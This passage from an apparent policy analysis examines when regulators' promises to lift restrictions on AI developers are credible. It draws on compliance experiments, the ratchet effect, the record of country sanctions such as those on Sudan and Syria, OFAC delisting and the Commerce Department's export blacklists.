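Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, ran a laboratory test that comes close to this model. In each round, 114 students at Purdue University decided whether to pay to comply with a rule. Students in good standing had a 20 percent chance of inspection and risked a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Those caught breaking the rule moved to a strict group, with a 50 percent chance of inspection and fines of 300. Students in the strict group who passed an inspection had a 10 percent chance of release in some sequences and a 90 percent chance in others. A student who always complied could therefore expect to wait about 20 rounds for release when the chance was 10 percent and just over two when it was 90 percent.

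The better chance of release reduced violations in the strict group at every level of compliance cost that the researchers compared.

| Cost of complying | Violations with a 10% chance of release | Violations with a 90% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 18% |
| 200 | 49% | 37% |
| 375 | 81% | 64% |

In the middle row, complying cost 200, while the expected fine for violating was only 150 (half of 300), so students who complied for money must have done so for the chance to leave. When the chance of release rose, perfectly calculating students would have gone from always violating to never violating, but violations fell by only 12 percentage points. At the highest cost, calculating students would not have changed their behaviour at all, yet violations fell by 17 points. Cason and Gangadharan conclude that people make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes cost more. The inequality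 is therefore better read as a tendency than as a threshold at which every developer changes its behaviour.

Evidence from real companies is less clear. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some polluting plants "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines. A plant can lose the label only by resolving all its outstanding violations. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2019) describes a Texas refinery that received the label in 2011 after a leak. It paid a doubled fine for another release in 2012, made two investments in pollution control, and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013. In the paper's data, high priority violators invested in pollution control in 17.5 percent of quarters, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary violators.

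The labelled plants also had worse problems to fix, so the prospect of losing the label explains only part of that difference. To account for this, the researchers modelled the plants' decisions and simulated other policies. The published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020) estimates that ending the escalating treatment would raise pollution damages by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. This estimate covers the whole system of inspections, fines and labels, and can't isolate the effect of the exit rule.

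### Why authorities break their promises

An authority may sincerely promise to lift a restriction and still find reasons not to lift it. By the time a repair is ready, a different official may hold the post, or the government may have found another use for the restriction, perhaps in a trade negotiation.

A regulator may ask for more once it sees what a developer can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses it in economic planning, where a factory that does well this year gets a more ambitious target next year and so has a reason to hold back. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) shows that the problem arises when a planner cannot commit to how it will revise the targets. A regulator that hasn't said what would satisfy it is in much the same position.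 If a developer shows that its new classifier blocks 99 percent of attacks, the regulator may make 99 percent the minimum and then ask for 99.9.

Suppose the first developer pays its $20 million, and the authority then demands a further change that costs $70 million. The developer will probably agree, because it cannot recover the first payment and the expected benefit of $80 million still exceeds $70 million. But a developer that anticipated the second demand would compare $80 million with the full $90 million and refuse to start, so the authority would not get even the original repair.

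Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid participants piece rates for a real task and found strong evidence of the ratchet effect, in which people hold back output because they expect good work to bring higher demands. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, also found substantial ratchet effects in a simulated labour market, but competition nearly eliminated them. Competition is not much help to an AI developer, because it cannot take its model to a rival regulator and still sell it in the same country.

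An authority also loses bargaining power when it lifts a restriction. Developers are responsive to officials while their models are offline, so an official with other requests may want to settle those first. The power to reimpose the restriction makes it easier for the official to lift it, but also makes getting the model back online less valuable to the developer, who may lose it again.

Fear of blame also gives officials a personal reason to ask for one more test, even when they think the repair is good. If an official lifts a suspension and an attacker uses the model against a hospital two months later, the newspapers will name the official. If the official refuses, the developer and its customers bear the loss, and nobody can prove that the refusal was unnecessary.

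An authority that expects to restrict other developers in the future has a reason to keep its promise to lift a restriction. *OFAC Issues FAQs on Delisting Petitions* (2017) reports a warning from Jack Lew, a former US Treasury Secretary, that if the government does not provide relief when sanctions succeed, "we undermine our own credibility". But the official who approves lifting the restriction takes the risk, while the benefit of keeping the promise goes mostly to whoever handles the next case.

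Targets notice when a restriction isn't lifted as promised. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research by Andrew Miller on armed groups whose associates the International Criminal Court had indicted. The groups' attacks on civilians fell substantially at first, but returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. Prosecutors may have good reasons never to drop a war crimes charge, but then they can't use it to improve behaviour for long.

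### Deterrence before the fault

A reliable way to get a restriction lifted has benefits, but it may also make developers less careful before any restriction exists, because they have less to fear from one.

In the example with the reliable promise, a restriction costs the developer $20 million for the repair plus a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million, for an expected cost of $30 million. Under the unreliable promise, the developer doesn't repair the model and has a 65 percent chance of losing the $100 million, so the expected cost is $65 million. Suppose extra testing before release would make a restriction ten percentage points less likely. The testing is worth $3 million to a developer that trusts the promise and $6.5 million to one that doesn't. If it costs $5 million, only the developer that distrusts the promise will pay for it. The reliable promise therefore leads the developer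 to repair faults after a restriction, but it also makes faults more common because the developer skips the extra testing.

This objection matters most when the harm comes before the restriction. If attackers have already used a model to break into a power company, repairing the model promptly does not help the company. The objection matters less for faults that reasonable care would not have prevented. If Anthropic is right that full resistance to jailbreaks is out of reach, the threat of a harsher suspension would not make models fully resistant, but it might still persuade developers to look harder for faults before release.

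The Purdue experiment doesn't show how large the effect is. Students in good standing violated somewhat more often when release from the strict group was easy (83 percent compared with 73 percent at the lowest of the three costs), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Violating was also the profitable choice for them under both rules, so there was little deterrence for easy release to weaken.

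An authority can avoid much of the trade-off by fining the developer for the original fault. The developer owes the fine whether or not it repairs the model, so the fine discourages carelessness without affecting the decision to repair. In the example, a $35 million fine would raise the cost of a restriction under the reliable promise back to $65 million. A longer suspension would also punish the developer, but it would reduce *V* and with it the incentive to repair. Lowering *q* also helps, because a developer that expects no rescue has more reason to fix the fault and no less reason to avoid it in the first place.

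This solution needs a legal power to fine, which the European Commission has over developers of general-purpose models. It also needs a way to tell carelessness from bad luck, because a regulator that fines every developer whose model turns out to have a fault will discourage developers from reporting faults.

### When the developer cannot or will not comply

The model assumes that paying *c* fixes the fault. But a repair may fail, as pollution-control investments sometimes do in the analysis by Blundell and colleagues. If the repair works with probability *s*, the developer tries it only when *s*(*p* − *q*)*V* exceeds *c*. With the reliable promise and the original figures, a developer needs at least a one-in-four chance of success to break even. If nobody knows how to fix the fault, even a reliable promise won't change the developer's behaviour. The authority can still offer a condition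 the developer can meet, such as removing the dangerous capability or limiting who may use it.

A developer may also decide that a suspended model isn't worth saving. If its next model is due in two months, regaining the old one adds little revenue, so *V* is small. The developer abandons the model, and the public is no worse off unless the successor has the same fault. Under a bar on the developer, *V* covers the company's whole business in that market, so the incentive to comply is stronger.

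The hardest cases are those where the developer values its refusal. If it complies, it loses *c* plus whatever it thinks the principle is worth. When Anthropic kept its two prohibitions in February, the engineering work needed to drop them was probably trivial compared with the damage that dropping them would have done to its policy and reputation. A more believable promise from Hegseth would have raised *p*, but perhaps not by enough to change Anthropic's decision.

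Reputation can make refusal worthwhile even for a developer with no principle at stake. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that weak states resist strong ones partly because a state that gives in looks like an easy target. Cebul and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the target expects more demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by yielding. If a developer fears only further demands from the authority seeking its compliance, a binding promise to make none should reassure it. But if it fears that other governments will see it yield and make their own demands, the authority can't make that promise on their behalf.

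Making the threat more severe may not work either. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that coercion can provoke people into greater resolve, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and concern for reputation explain this effect. In the simple model, a bigger threatened loss always makes compliance more attractive. But a provoked developer may also place more value on refusing, which could leave the authority further from the repair it wanted.

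## What does the record of sanctions on countries show?

If a believable promise of relief makes compliance worthwhile, sanctions with clearly stated exit conditions should end sooner than sanctions without them. Researchers can test this against the hundreds of sanctions that governments and international bodies have imposed on countries and lifted since 1990.

### The termination data

*International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) introduced a dataset of 399 cases, covering every sanction that the EU, the UN, the United States and regional organisations imposed on a country between 1990 and 2018 or already had in place in 1990. *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Grauvogel, Attia and Valencia, 2024) defines a sanction as a government-led restriction that pursues political objectives towards another country, its leaders or entities directly associated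 with it.

Attia and Grauvogel coded official documents rather than the media reports that earlier datasets relied on. They recorded whether each sanction had an expiry date (a sunset clause), whether officials had to review it, and whether the documents included conditions for lifting it. They also recorded partial easing, which distinguishes a sanction that a government dismantles over four years from one that it lifts all at once.

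By 2018, governments and organisations had lifted more than 73 percent of the sanctions they had imposed. Sanctions with clear termination requirements ended sooner. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the government or organisation that imposed them changed its goals while they were in force or had invested in monitoring.

Many senders still do not write clear conditions. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel 2019) used an earlier version of the data, with 292 cases, and found that more than a third of the US documents imposing sanctions stated no clear objective. Only 5 percent of US decisions had an expiry date, and around 10 percent provided for a review. Most UN cases had both a review and clear requirements for relief. Yet UN sanctions lasted seven years on average and US sanctions eight, so reviews and clear requirements can't have made a very large difference by themselves.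 Most UN sanctions concern armed conflicts, which are hard to end however well the Security Council words its resolutions.

A sanction that ends quickly may still have failed. In 2003 the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries to make them formally exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court. The demand was very clear, but in 2009 President Obama lifted the sanctions on 44 countries that had refused it. According to *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a summary by GIGA, the German institute where the dataset's creators work, targets comply completely in less than a third of cases.

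Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, analysed compliance by targets separately from surrender by senders. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak or their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to give up when they were politically aligned with the target or had changed leaders. An approaching election could bring a change of leader, so in the model of the developer's decision to repair, it raises *q*, the chance that the restriction ends anyway, and gives the developer a reason to wait.

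In a thesis on the 245 US cases in the dataset, Hedman looked at whether sanctions succeeded, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. Clear termination requirements made success more likely, especially for new sanctions. Expiry dates and oversight bodies had no statistically significant effect. Reviews were associated with less success, but not consistently enough to rely on the finding.

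### Why the clear conditions may not deserve the credit

Senders probably state clear conditions most often when their demands are easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that senders make easy demands in 100 sanctions that last two years each, and hard demands in another 100 that last ten. They write clear conditions for 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones. The sanctions with clear conditions will then last 3.6 years on average and the rest 8.4, even if the wording has no effect.

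Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing sanctions with similar goals. They still cannot easily observe how much a sender wanted the dispute to end, and a government that wants a settlement is more likely both to write down its terms and to accept a partial concession. The finding about monitoring has the same weakness. Attia and Grauvogel suggested in 2019 that senders who invest heavily in committees and expert panels become reluctant to lift failed sanctions. But senders may also set up panels for conflicts they expect to last.

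*Biased Coercion* (Attia 2023) found that domestic politics also affects when US presidents end sanctions. They were more likely to do so when their party was strong in Congress, and high approval ratings made them more likely to give up without getting what they had demanded. Sanctions with congressional oversight lasted longer, and presidents were less likely to lift them before achieving the goal. Oversight may therefore stop an official from giving in too easily, but it also makes it harder to end a sanction that isn't working.

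Standard criteria do not guarantee equal treatment either. US law provides for sanctions on countries that do too little against human trafficking, and the executive branch assesses each country. Attia and Grauvogel found that officials judged trade partners and key allies more leniently and were more likely to waive the sanctions on them. An AI regulator could similarly favor a developer whose models its own government uses.

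The statistics give only moderate support for explicit conditions. They fit the theory, and Hedman's result suggests that not all of the shorter sanctions ended in surrender. But a regulator can't use them to estimate how much sooner a given restriction would end if it included a written condition.

### Sudan's five tracks

The United States imposed comprehensive sanctions on Sudan in 1997. After a long estrangement, officials from the two countries began meeting regularly and agreed on steps that Sudan would take. Enough Project's *The July Deadline Won't Work* (2017) lists these steps as five "tracks". Sudan was to cooperate on counterterrorism, help counter the Lord's Resistance Army (a rebel group), stop fighting in its own conflict areas, end its support for armed opposition groups in South Sudan, and let humanitarian aid through.

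On 13 January 2017, a week before he left office, Obama temporarily eased the sanctions on Sudan to reward about six months of progress. His order, *Recognizing Positive Actions by the Government of Sudan* (White House, 2017), would make the relief permanent on 12 July if the Secretary of State had by then sent the president a report and published a notice that Sudan had "sustained the positive actions that gave rise to this order". The Secretary had to consult the Treasury, the intelligence chief and the head of the US aid agency before publishing the notice.

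This exit condition is fairly complete because it names the decision-maker, requires evidence and sets a date. But the order did not specify how many clashes in a conflict area, or how many blocked aid convoys, would mean that Sudan had failed to "sustain" its progress, so the Secretary could defend a finding either way.

The deadline was also flexible. On 11 July, one day before it, President Trump moved it to 12 October because his administration wanted more time. Steptoe's *President Trump Delays Decision on Permanent Rollback of Sudan Sanctions* notes that the temporary relief stayed in place, so Sudan could keep trading, but with less certainty. The topics covered by the five-track plan may have changed too. According to a news report carried by Ethiopanorama (2017), the State Department said in July that Sudan's commitment to the sanctions on North Korea was part of the plan, though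 none of the published tracks mentions North Korea.

The US government kept its promise, though three months late. On 6 October the State Department announced that it would revoke the sanctions from 12 October, after what its spokesperson Nauert (2017) called a "16-month diplomatic effort" in *Statement by Spokesperson Heather Nauert*. A new administration from the other party had honoured its predecessor's commitment, a better outcome than a pessimist would expect from Pauly's assurance dilemma.

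Critics thought the bargain was bad. The Enough Project, a US advocacy group, argued that Obama had given up leverage just as the sanctions were beginning to have an effect, and that the new administration had only begun to appoint the people who could track Sudan's progress. It also objected, in *The Missing Track* (2017), that the plan left out peace and human rights. More than 50 members of Congress asked Trump to delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions Relief for Sudan*. In *Time to Repeal US Sanctions*, Crisis Group called lifting the sanctions "the better of two imperfect options" and wanted new targeted sanctions ready in case Sudan broke its commitments.

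Critics seem right that the United States should have included human rights in its demands from the start. But adding the demand in mid-2017 would have taught Sudan that if it met five conditions, the United States would add a sixth. The Enough Project saw this problem and proposed a separate track with its own targeted sanctions rather than a change to the existing plan.

Sudan did not get all the relief it might have expected. The sanctions programmes for Darfur and South Sudan continued, and Sudan stayed on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, where it had been since 1993. It came off that list only in December 2020, after a new government had agreed to pay $335 million to victims of terrorist attacks. Compensation was not one of the five tracks. According to Portela (2025), senders generally tend to leave a residual measure in place after the main dispute is over, unless rules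 govern how the sanctions end. She adds that sunset clauses have made it easier to end UN sanctions. This is compatible with Hedman's finding, because an expiry date can help end a sanction without making the target comply.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, divides its conditions into much smaller parts. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. Each country commits to an action plan made up of separate items with deadlines. FATF meets three times a year and publishes what each country still has to do. When a country has largely completed its plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms have started to work and that the government intends to sustain them. FATF can then remove the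 country from the list.

FATF added Pakistan to its list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26. FATF kept it on the list for the remaining item. It also added a second plan of seven items because a regional evaluation had found other weaknesses. A year later FATF judged both plans substantially complete and authorised a visit. It removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022.

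The second plan looks like the ratchet effect, and Pakistan had reason to resent it. But the new items came from a published evaluation, and Pakistan could see in writing how many were left. A country facing a vague condition could not have known how much it still had to do.

Listing seems to change countries' laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing, largely because they feared how banks and investors would react. Changing what countries do in practice is harder. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its standards, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still implemented them poorly. Those figures cover both listed and unlisted countries, so they don't measure the effect of listing. They do show that a country can have satisfactory laws and still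 enforce them poorly, which is why FATF sends people to check before it removes a country from the list.

### When banks stay away

An authority can lift a restriction as promised and still deliver little relief. *The shadow of sanctions* (Raynor, 2022) traced how financial firms responded to sanctions relief for Iran (2010–2015), North Korea (2002–2007) and Libya (1996–2008). In each case, the firms' willingness to return matched whether the US Treasury had used blacklisting.

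Raynor's explanation depends on the difference between primary and secondary sanctions. Primary sanctions bind people and companies in the country imposing them. Secondary sanctions threaten foreign firms that deal with the target, such as a German bank with an Iranian customer. A bank that has spent years avoiding such customers for fear of US penalties remains wary after the legal prohibition ends. Raynor calls this "reputational risk".

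A bank's caution can be rational. Suppose an Iranian customer would bring in $2 million a year, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that the customer has hidden ties to someone still on a blacklist. If the penalty would be $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, so the bank should refuse the business even though the law now allows it.

In 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the authorities there froze about $25 million of North Korean money. The US government agreed in 2007 that North Korea could have the money back, but commercial banks would not handle the transfer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank eventually had to help move it.

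Other businesses also regularly keep the measures they adopted because of sanctions after the sanctions have ended, according to *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024). They have already paid for the blocking software and trained the staff, and they are not fined for being too careful.

Stigma of this kind reduces *V*, the value of returning to the market. In the earlier example with a reliable promise, a $20 million repair raised the developer's expected revenue by $80 million. If customers who account for four-fifths of its sales stay away after the restriction ends, the gain falls to $16 million. That is less than the cost of the repair, so the developer will not make it, even though the authority's promise is still reliable.

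### Syria after Assad

The sanctions against Bashar al-Assad's government remained in force after rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new rulers had not met a condition for lifting them, because the sanctions were written for Assad's government.

On 12 May 2025, the law firm McDermott (2025) described the EU, the UK and the United States as easing sanctions on Syria cautiously and in coordination. The next day, Trump announced that the United States would lift its sanctions, and on 20 May the EU announced the end of its economic sanctions. Franziska Schreiber called this a "leap of faith" because violence and human rights violations continued. She argued that the EU should make reliable commitments while keeping the option to sanction more people responsible for abuses.

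The law took longer to change than the policy. Congress did not repeal the Caesar Act, the main US sanctions statute on Syria, until December 2025. Before then, the administration relied on 180-day waivers, which were long enough for a shipment of medicine but not much use to a company deciding whether to build a power station.

Just Security's *Sanctions Reduction Mechanisms* argued during the Syria debate that Western leaders "have absolutely no idea how to lift" sanctions once a war ends. This is too harsh about their speed, since the main decisions took a week, but fairer about their method. Nobody outside government could have predicted in early May what would happen by the end of the month, and a Syrian official who wanted to earn relief would not have known which reforms to start with.

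### Four dilemmas

Some of these failures come from poor planning, but others reflect trade-offs. *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, identifies four: clarity against flexibility, coalition size against manageability, timing against leverage, and reversibility against credibility.

When the condition for lifting sanctions is clear, the target knows what it must do, but the sender can get stuck if the target won't do it. Western governments said that Russia must reverse its annexation of Crimea. By 2019, Russia was unlikely to do so, and those governments had no other plan for ending the sanctions. A vague condition would have left room for a compromise but given Russia less reason to offer one.

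*Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution* (Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret, 2021) describes how a sender whose original goals no longer fit can end the old sanctions completely and immediately impose new ones with new goals, as the UN did repeatedly in Liberia. The sender keeps its flexibility, but it has to state and defend the new demand openly instead of quietly adding it to the old sanctions.

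A larger coalition applies more pressure but is harder to coordinate when it is time to lift sanctions. More than 50 of the 109 countries in the 2019 data faced sanctions from several senders at once, and those senders lifted them in the same year in less than a third of cases. A European diplomat interviewed by Attia and Grauvogel said that when the EU eased its sanctions on Zimbabwe and the United States kept its own, people there tended to confuse the two. The EU therefore sent no clear message by easing its sanctions.

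The argument over Sudan was mainly about timing. If the sender eases sanctions early, it may lose its leverage, but if it waits for complete success, the target sees no reward for partial progress. Hudáková and colleagues examined 11 cases of easing and found at least some success in all but Haiti, where the UN had suspended its sanctions fully and indefinitely. They argue that the worry about leverage can be answered because a sender can always reverse its concession. But "some success" is a generous standard, since it includes Belarus, Myanmar and Afghanistan under the Taliban, where the success did not last.

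Their reply also faces Clingendael's last dilemma, which is that the easier sanctions are to restore, the less anyone will invest once they are lifted. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. When it announced a 60-day reprieve for Iran in June 2026, Dawn's *Why undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy* (2026) reported that unwinding the restrictions could take years. A government that wants businesses to return probably has to limit its own power to reimpose sanctions, which few governments like doing.

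### Which lessons apply to AI companies?

A model suspension over a technical fault should be easier to end than a sanction. Sudan's rulers had to change how they fought a war, and no repeatable test could show whether they had done so. Engineers can attack a repaired model a thousand times in an afternoon and count the failures. A regulator with such a test therefore has much less reason than a Secretary of State had to use a criterion as loose as "sustained the positive actions".

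Bars on developers are closer to the cases above, because the authority has to judge conduct and intentions. The grey list offers a reasonable pattern for them, with numbered items, public progress reports, and a visit to check whether the company follows its new procedures. But its pace would be ruinous for a developer, since Pakistan needed more than four years and an AI model can lose most of its commercial value within months. Sudan's arrangement, in which relief began provisionally while officials watched for another six months, suits a fast market better.

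Companies can also escape restrictions in ways that most countries cannot. They can sue the sender in its own courts, as Anthropic did, and lobby its politicians. IGCC's *Between Power and Promise* gives the example of the US "AI diffusion rule", which would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Industry lobbied successfully against it, and the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 before companies had to comply. A well-connected developer may therefore estimate that *q* is quite high and spend money on lawyers instead of repairs. But a developer restricted by its home government cannot easily move abroad, whereas a sanctioned country can look for other trading partners, as Cuba did with the Soviet Union.

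Raynor's mechanism probably applies best to AI restrictions, and it implies that the two restrictions on Anthropic would have different effects after they were lifted. The Commerce Department's order in June put a duty on Anthropic alone, so its customers had little to fear from returning once the order ended. Hegseth's announcement in February worked more like a secondary sanction, because he told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. If the Pentagon lifts its bar, a cautious contractor may still avoid Claude in case a later Secretary brings the bar back. To prevent that, the Pentagon would also have to promise contractors in writing not to penalise them for contracts they sign while the bar is lifted.

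## How have blacklisted companies been readmitted?

Countries usually get sanctions lifted through diplomacy, but a blacklisted company generally has to apply. Authorities differ greatly in how much they tell the applicant. The US Treasury expects a company to show that the grounds for its listing no longer hold, although the Treasury may keep most of those grounds secret. The World Bank sets a debarred firm a minimum term and a compliance programme, and an official checks whether the firm has met these conditions. The US Commerce Department's export blacklists, and its 2018 settlement with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, fall between these two approaches.

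### Petitioning the Treasury

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions for the Treasury, keeps a list of people and companies whose US assets it has frozen and with whom Americans generally may not do business. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* of June 2026 describes two arguments a company can make for removal. It can argue that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the listing, using evidence that existed at the time, or that circumstances have since changed, for example because it has stopped all the activity that OFAC could sanction. A company listed under two executive orders has to answer both.

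The second argument is the closest thing OFAC has to an exit condition, but the company must change before it learns whether the change is enough. The regulation lets it propose remedial steps, such as a corporate reorganisation, but according to the guide, such steps "are not a substitute for establishing a change in circumstances". A company that offers to sell a subsidiary in return for delisting therefore gets no commitment from OFAC.

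The company also can't be sure what OFAC will accept as real change. The guide lists resignation from a post as an example. Yet OFAC listed the gold refiner in *Goetz v. Gacki* in March 2022 even though he had, in the court's words, "nominally stepped down" from leading his company. OFAC had reason to look past his title, since a founder can keep control without one, but the guide doesn't explain how a founder could prove that he had given up control.

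OFAC withholds much of its evidence from blacklisted companies. Erich Ferrari, a Washington lawyer who represents blacklisted clients, describes the process in a chapter of Gordon's *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability* (2025). OFAC sets out its reasons in an "evidentiary memorandum". On request it will quickly provide a "courtesy document", which its *Reconsideration Request Form* describes as a redacted list of sources. To get the memorandum itself, the company has to sue or file a freedom-of-information request, and the copy it receives may be almost entirely blacked out. Courts allow OFAC to rely on classified evidence that the company never sees.

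Ferrari compares petitioners to people "aiming at a moving target while blindfolded". The target moves because OFAC can replace a ground it can no longer defend with a new one, and the company then has to start again. Courts have also held that OFAC may keep someone on the list for conduct that ended years ago if the executive order describes the offence in the past tense, so a company can lawfully remain listed even after proving that it stopped.

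The process is also slow. In 2017 OFAC said it would send a first questionnaire within 90 days of a petition, according to ACSS (2017), a professional association for sanctions specialists. Ferrari told Leáñez (2021) that a case usually involves two or three questionnaires, that each new one typically comes six to nine months after the client answers the last, and that the final decision takes about another six to nine months. Those figures add up to 15 to 30 months, not counting the time the client spends answering. Some cases take longer. One petitioner, Pejcic, applied in 2017 and was refused in December 2019, after suing over the delay.

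### Who gets off the list?

Ferrari, a lawyer, estimates that of the cases he knows of that argued insufficient basis, OFAC has denied about 90 percent and has granted none since 2017. He notes that there seem to be no public data to check these figures against. OFAC corrects some obvious mistakes quickly. It removed two Italian companies after discovering that their owner shared a name with the Alessandro Bazzoni it had meant to sanction.

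Total removals are much higher than his experience suggests. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), an annual count by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that OFAC removed 212 people and companies in 2020. The 2022 edition counted 787 removals in 2021. About 83 percent of those came under drug-trafficking programmes, where CNAS thinks targets often do change their behaviour.

Many removals have nothing to do with reform. An order of June 2025 allowed OFAC to remove more than 500 Syria-related parties from its sanctions lists at once, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). In May 2026 OFAC removed 76 outdated entries, including dead people and scrapped ships, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*. It removed 84 more in July. Total removals therefore don't show how often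 OFAC removes companies that reformed, which a company deciding whether to reform needs to know.

Relatively few sanctions targets ask to be removed. In its filing *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, OFAC expected about 300 submissions a year through a new online portal, whereas it listed more than 3,000 people and companies in 2024. Many of those targets, such as arms dealers and terrorist financiers, presumably don't intend to reform. Ferrari says that others don't apply because they consider the process political and can't tell how long it will take.

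### Complaints from both sides

Ferrari wants OFAC to give each petitioner an unclassified summary of the case against it, a timetable, and a list of "deliverables", such as ending a particular business relationship or selling certain assets. The list would make a vague condition explicit. European lawyers Sebastiaan Bennink and Sarah Reilly similarly complained to Leáñez that the EU has no express criteria for delisting. They said negotiators discussed adding some to the EU's 2020 human rights sanctions but left them out.

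The Treasury defends careful review as a way to protect the credibility of the sanctions system. *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* states that the "power and integrity" of sanctions depend partly on a willingness to remove names, and a Treasury official told Al-Monitor (2026) that sanctions are not "a forever tool". OFAC (2026) acknowledged that repeated rounds of questions can delay a decision, so it opened an online portal on 29 June 2026 to collect the necessary information at the start.

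The portal may well save a petitioner one round of questions. It doesn't resolve Ferrari's main complaint, since petitioners still get only the redacted list of sources. When OFAC consulted the public on the portal's design, one commenter asked it to provide exhibits from the record at the start and to publish statistics on outcomes. OFAC adopted some of the suggestions and wrote that budget and technology kept it from adopting them all.

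Human rights campaigners think some sanctions are lifted too easily. *Dubious Delistings*, a Just Security article by staff at the advocacy group Human Rights First, counts at least 145 removals between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, compared with just under 200 in President Biden's four years. The count excludes terrorism and drug cases and the closure of whole programmes. Some of these targets may have reformed, but the government often gave no explanation. The article recommends that officials state, when they impose a sanction, what would lead them to lift it.

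Strayer and Harb (2026) describe how Central Romana, a Dominican sugar producer, left a different US blacklist. In November 2022 customs officials banned imports from the company over evidence of forced labour. The company spent heavily on lobbying. In April 2025 the government lifted the ban, despite evidence that the company had not taken the remedial steps customs officials generally recommend. If that account is right, other companies will conclude that they can get a restriction lifted without fixing the problem that led to it.

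Both complaints arise because OFAC does not state what would be enough for release. Without that standard, a reformed company can't show that it deserves to be released, and outsiders can't show that a well-connected company does not deserve it. Secrecy is sometimes necessary to protect informants, but OFAC could tell a company which business to close without revealing who reported it.

Companies can also get off a blacklist by suing, though this mainly helps those that were wrongly listed. In 2021, a federal court found that the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence for listing Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a military company, because the technology the Pentagon cited was common in consumer electronics. Xiaomi won by challenging the original decision, much as Anthropic is trying to do. This approach is little help to a company that was rightly listed and has since reformed.

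### The Entity List

Exporters need a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and officials often refuse to grant one. The department can list a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) counts 523 additions to the list in 2024 and 183 in 2025.

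To get off the list, a company writes to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single sceptical department can block it. If four departments voted independently and each had a 90 percent chance of accepting a deserving application, all four would accept it only 66 percent of the time. Real departments confer, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

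The committee is supposed to vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal, although its members can agree to wait. That is much faster than OFAC. The rules don't set a clear criterion for readmission. The applicant has to persuade several departments that it no longer threatens US interests, and they may disagree about what those interests are.

### A deadline for inspections

The department's Unverified List has a much clearer exit condition. It is for foreign companies that officials have been unable to verify as reliable, and a company can be listed without doing anything wrong. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions when selling to a listed company and must obtain a signed statement about how it will use the goods. Before removing a company, officials normally carry out an end-use check, visiting it to confirm that it exists and uses American goods as it said it would.

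This condition had a serious flaw in China, because US officials couldn't visit without the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation. They complained that the ministry had blocked checks for about two years. On 7 October 2022 Matthew Axelrod, the department's head of export enforcement, set two deadlines. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after the US requested it, the department would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List.

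Removals then increased. The department took nine companies off the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, another 25 Chinese companies in December, and 27 more in August 2023. A removal normally requires a completed check, so checks in China must have increased too.

The policy can't explain all of this. Officials had completed the checks behind the first nine removals before the deadlines existed. They had also added dozens of Chinese companies to the list during 2022, so there were more to remove. Relations between the two governments also changed. Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2022, and the August removals came days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing. On 7 October the department had also announced broad controls on chip exports to China, which gave Chinese companies more reason to worry about US blacklists.

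The easing of China's pandemic restrictions is a weaker explanation for the December removals, because Beijing dropped most of the restrictions only about a week earlier. Twenty-five removals in ten weeks, after two years of obstruction, suggest that the deadlines helped. But the same deadlines failed in Russia, which was at war in Ukraine and had little interest in cooperating. The department moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December because it could not check them.

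The deadlines put pressure on governments, but companies faced the consequences. A company willing to cooperate fully with an inspection could still end up on the Entity List if its government refused to allow it. The timetable also specified when a restriction would get worse, but not how soon officials had to remove a company that passed inspection.

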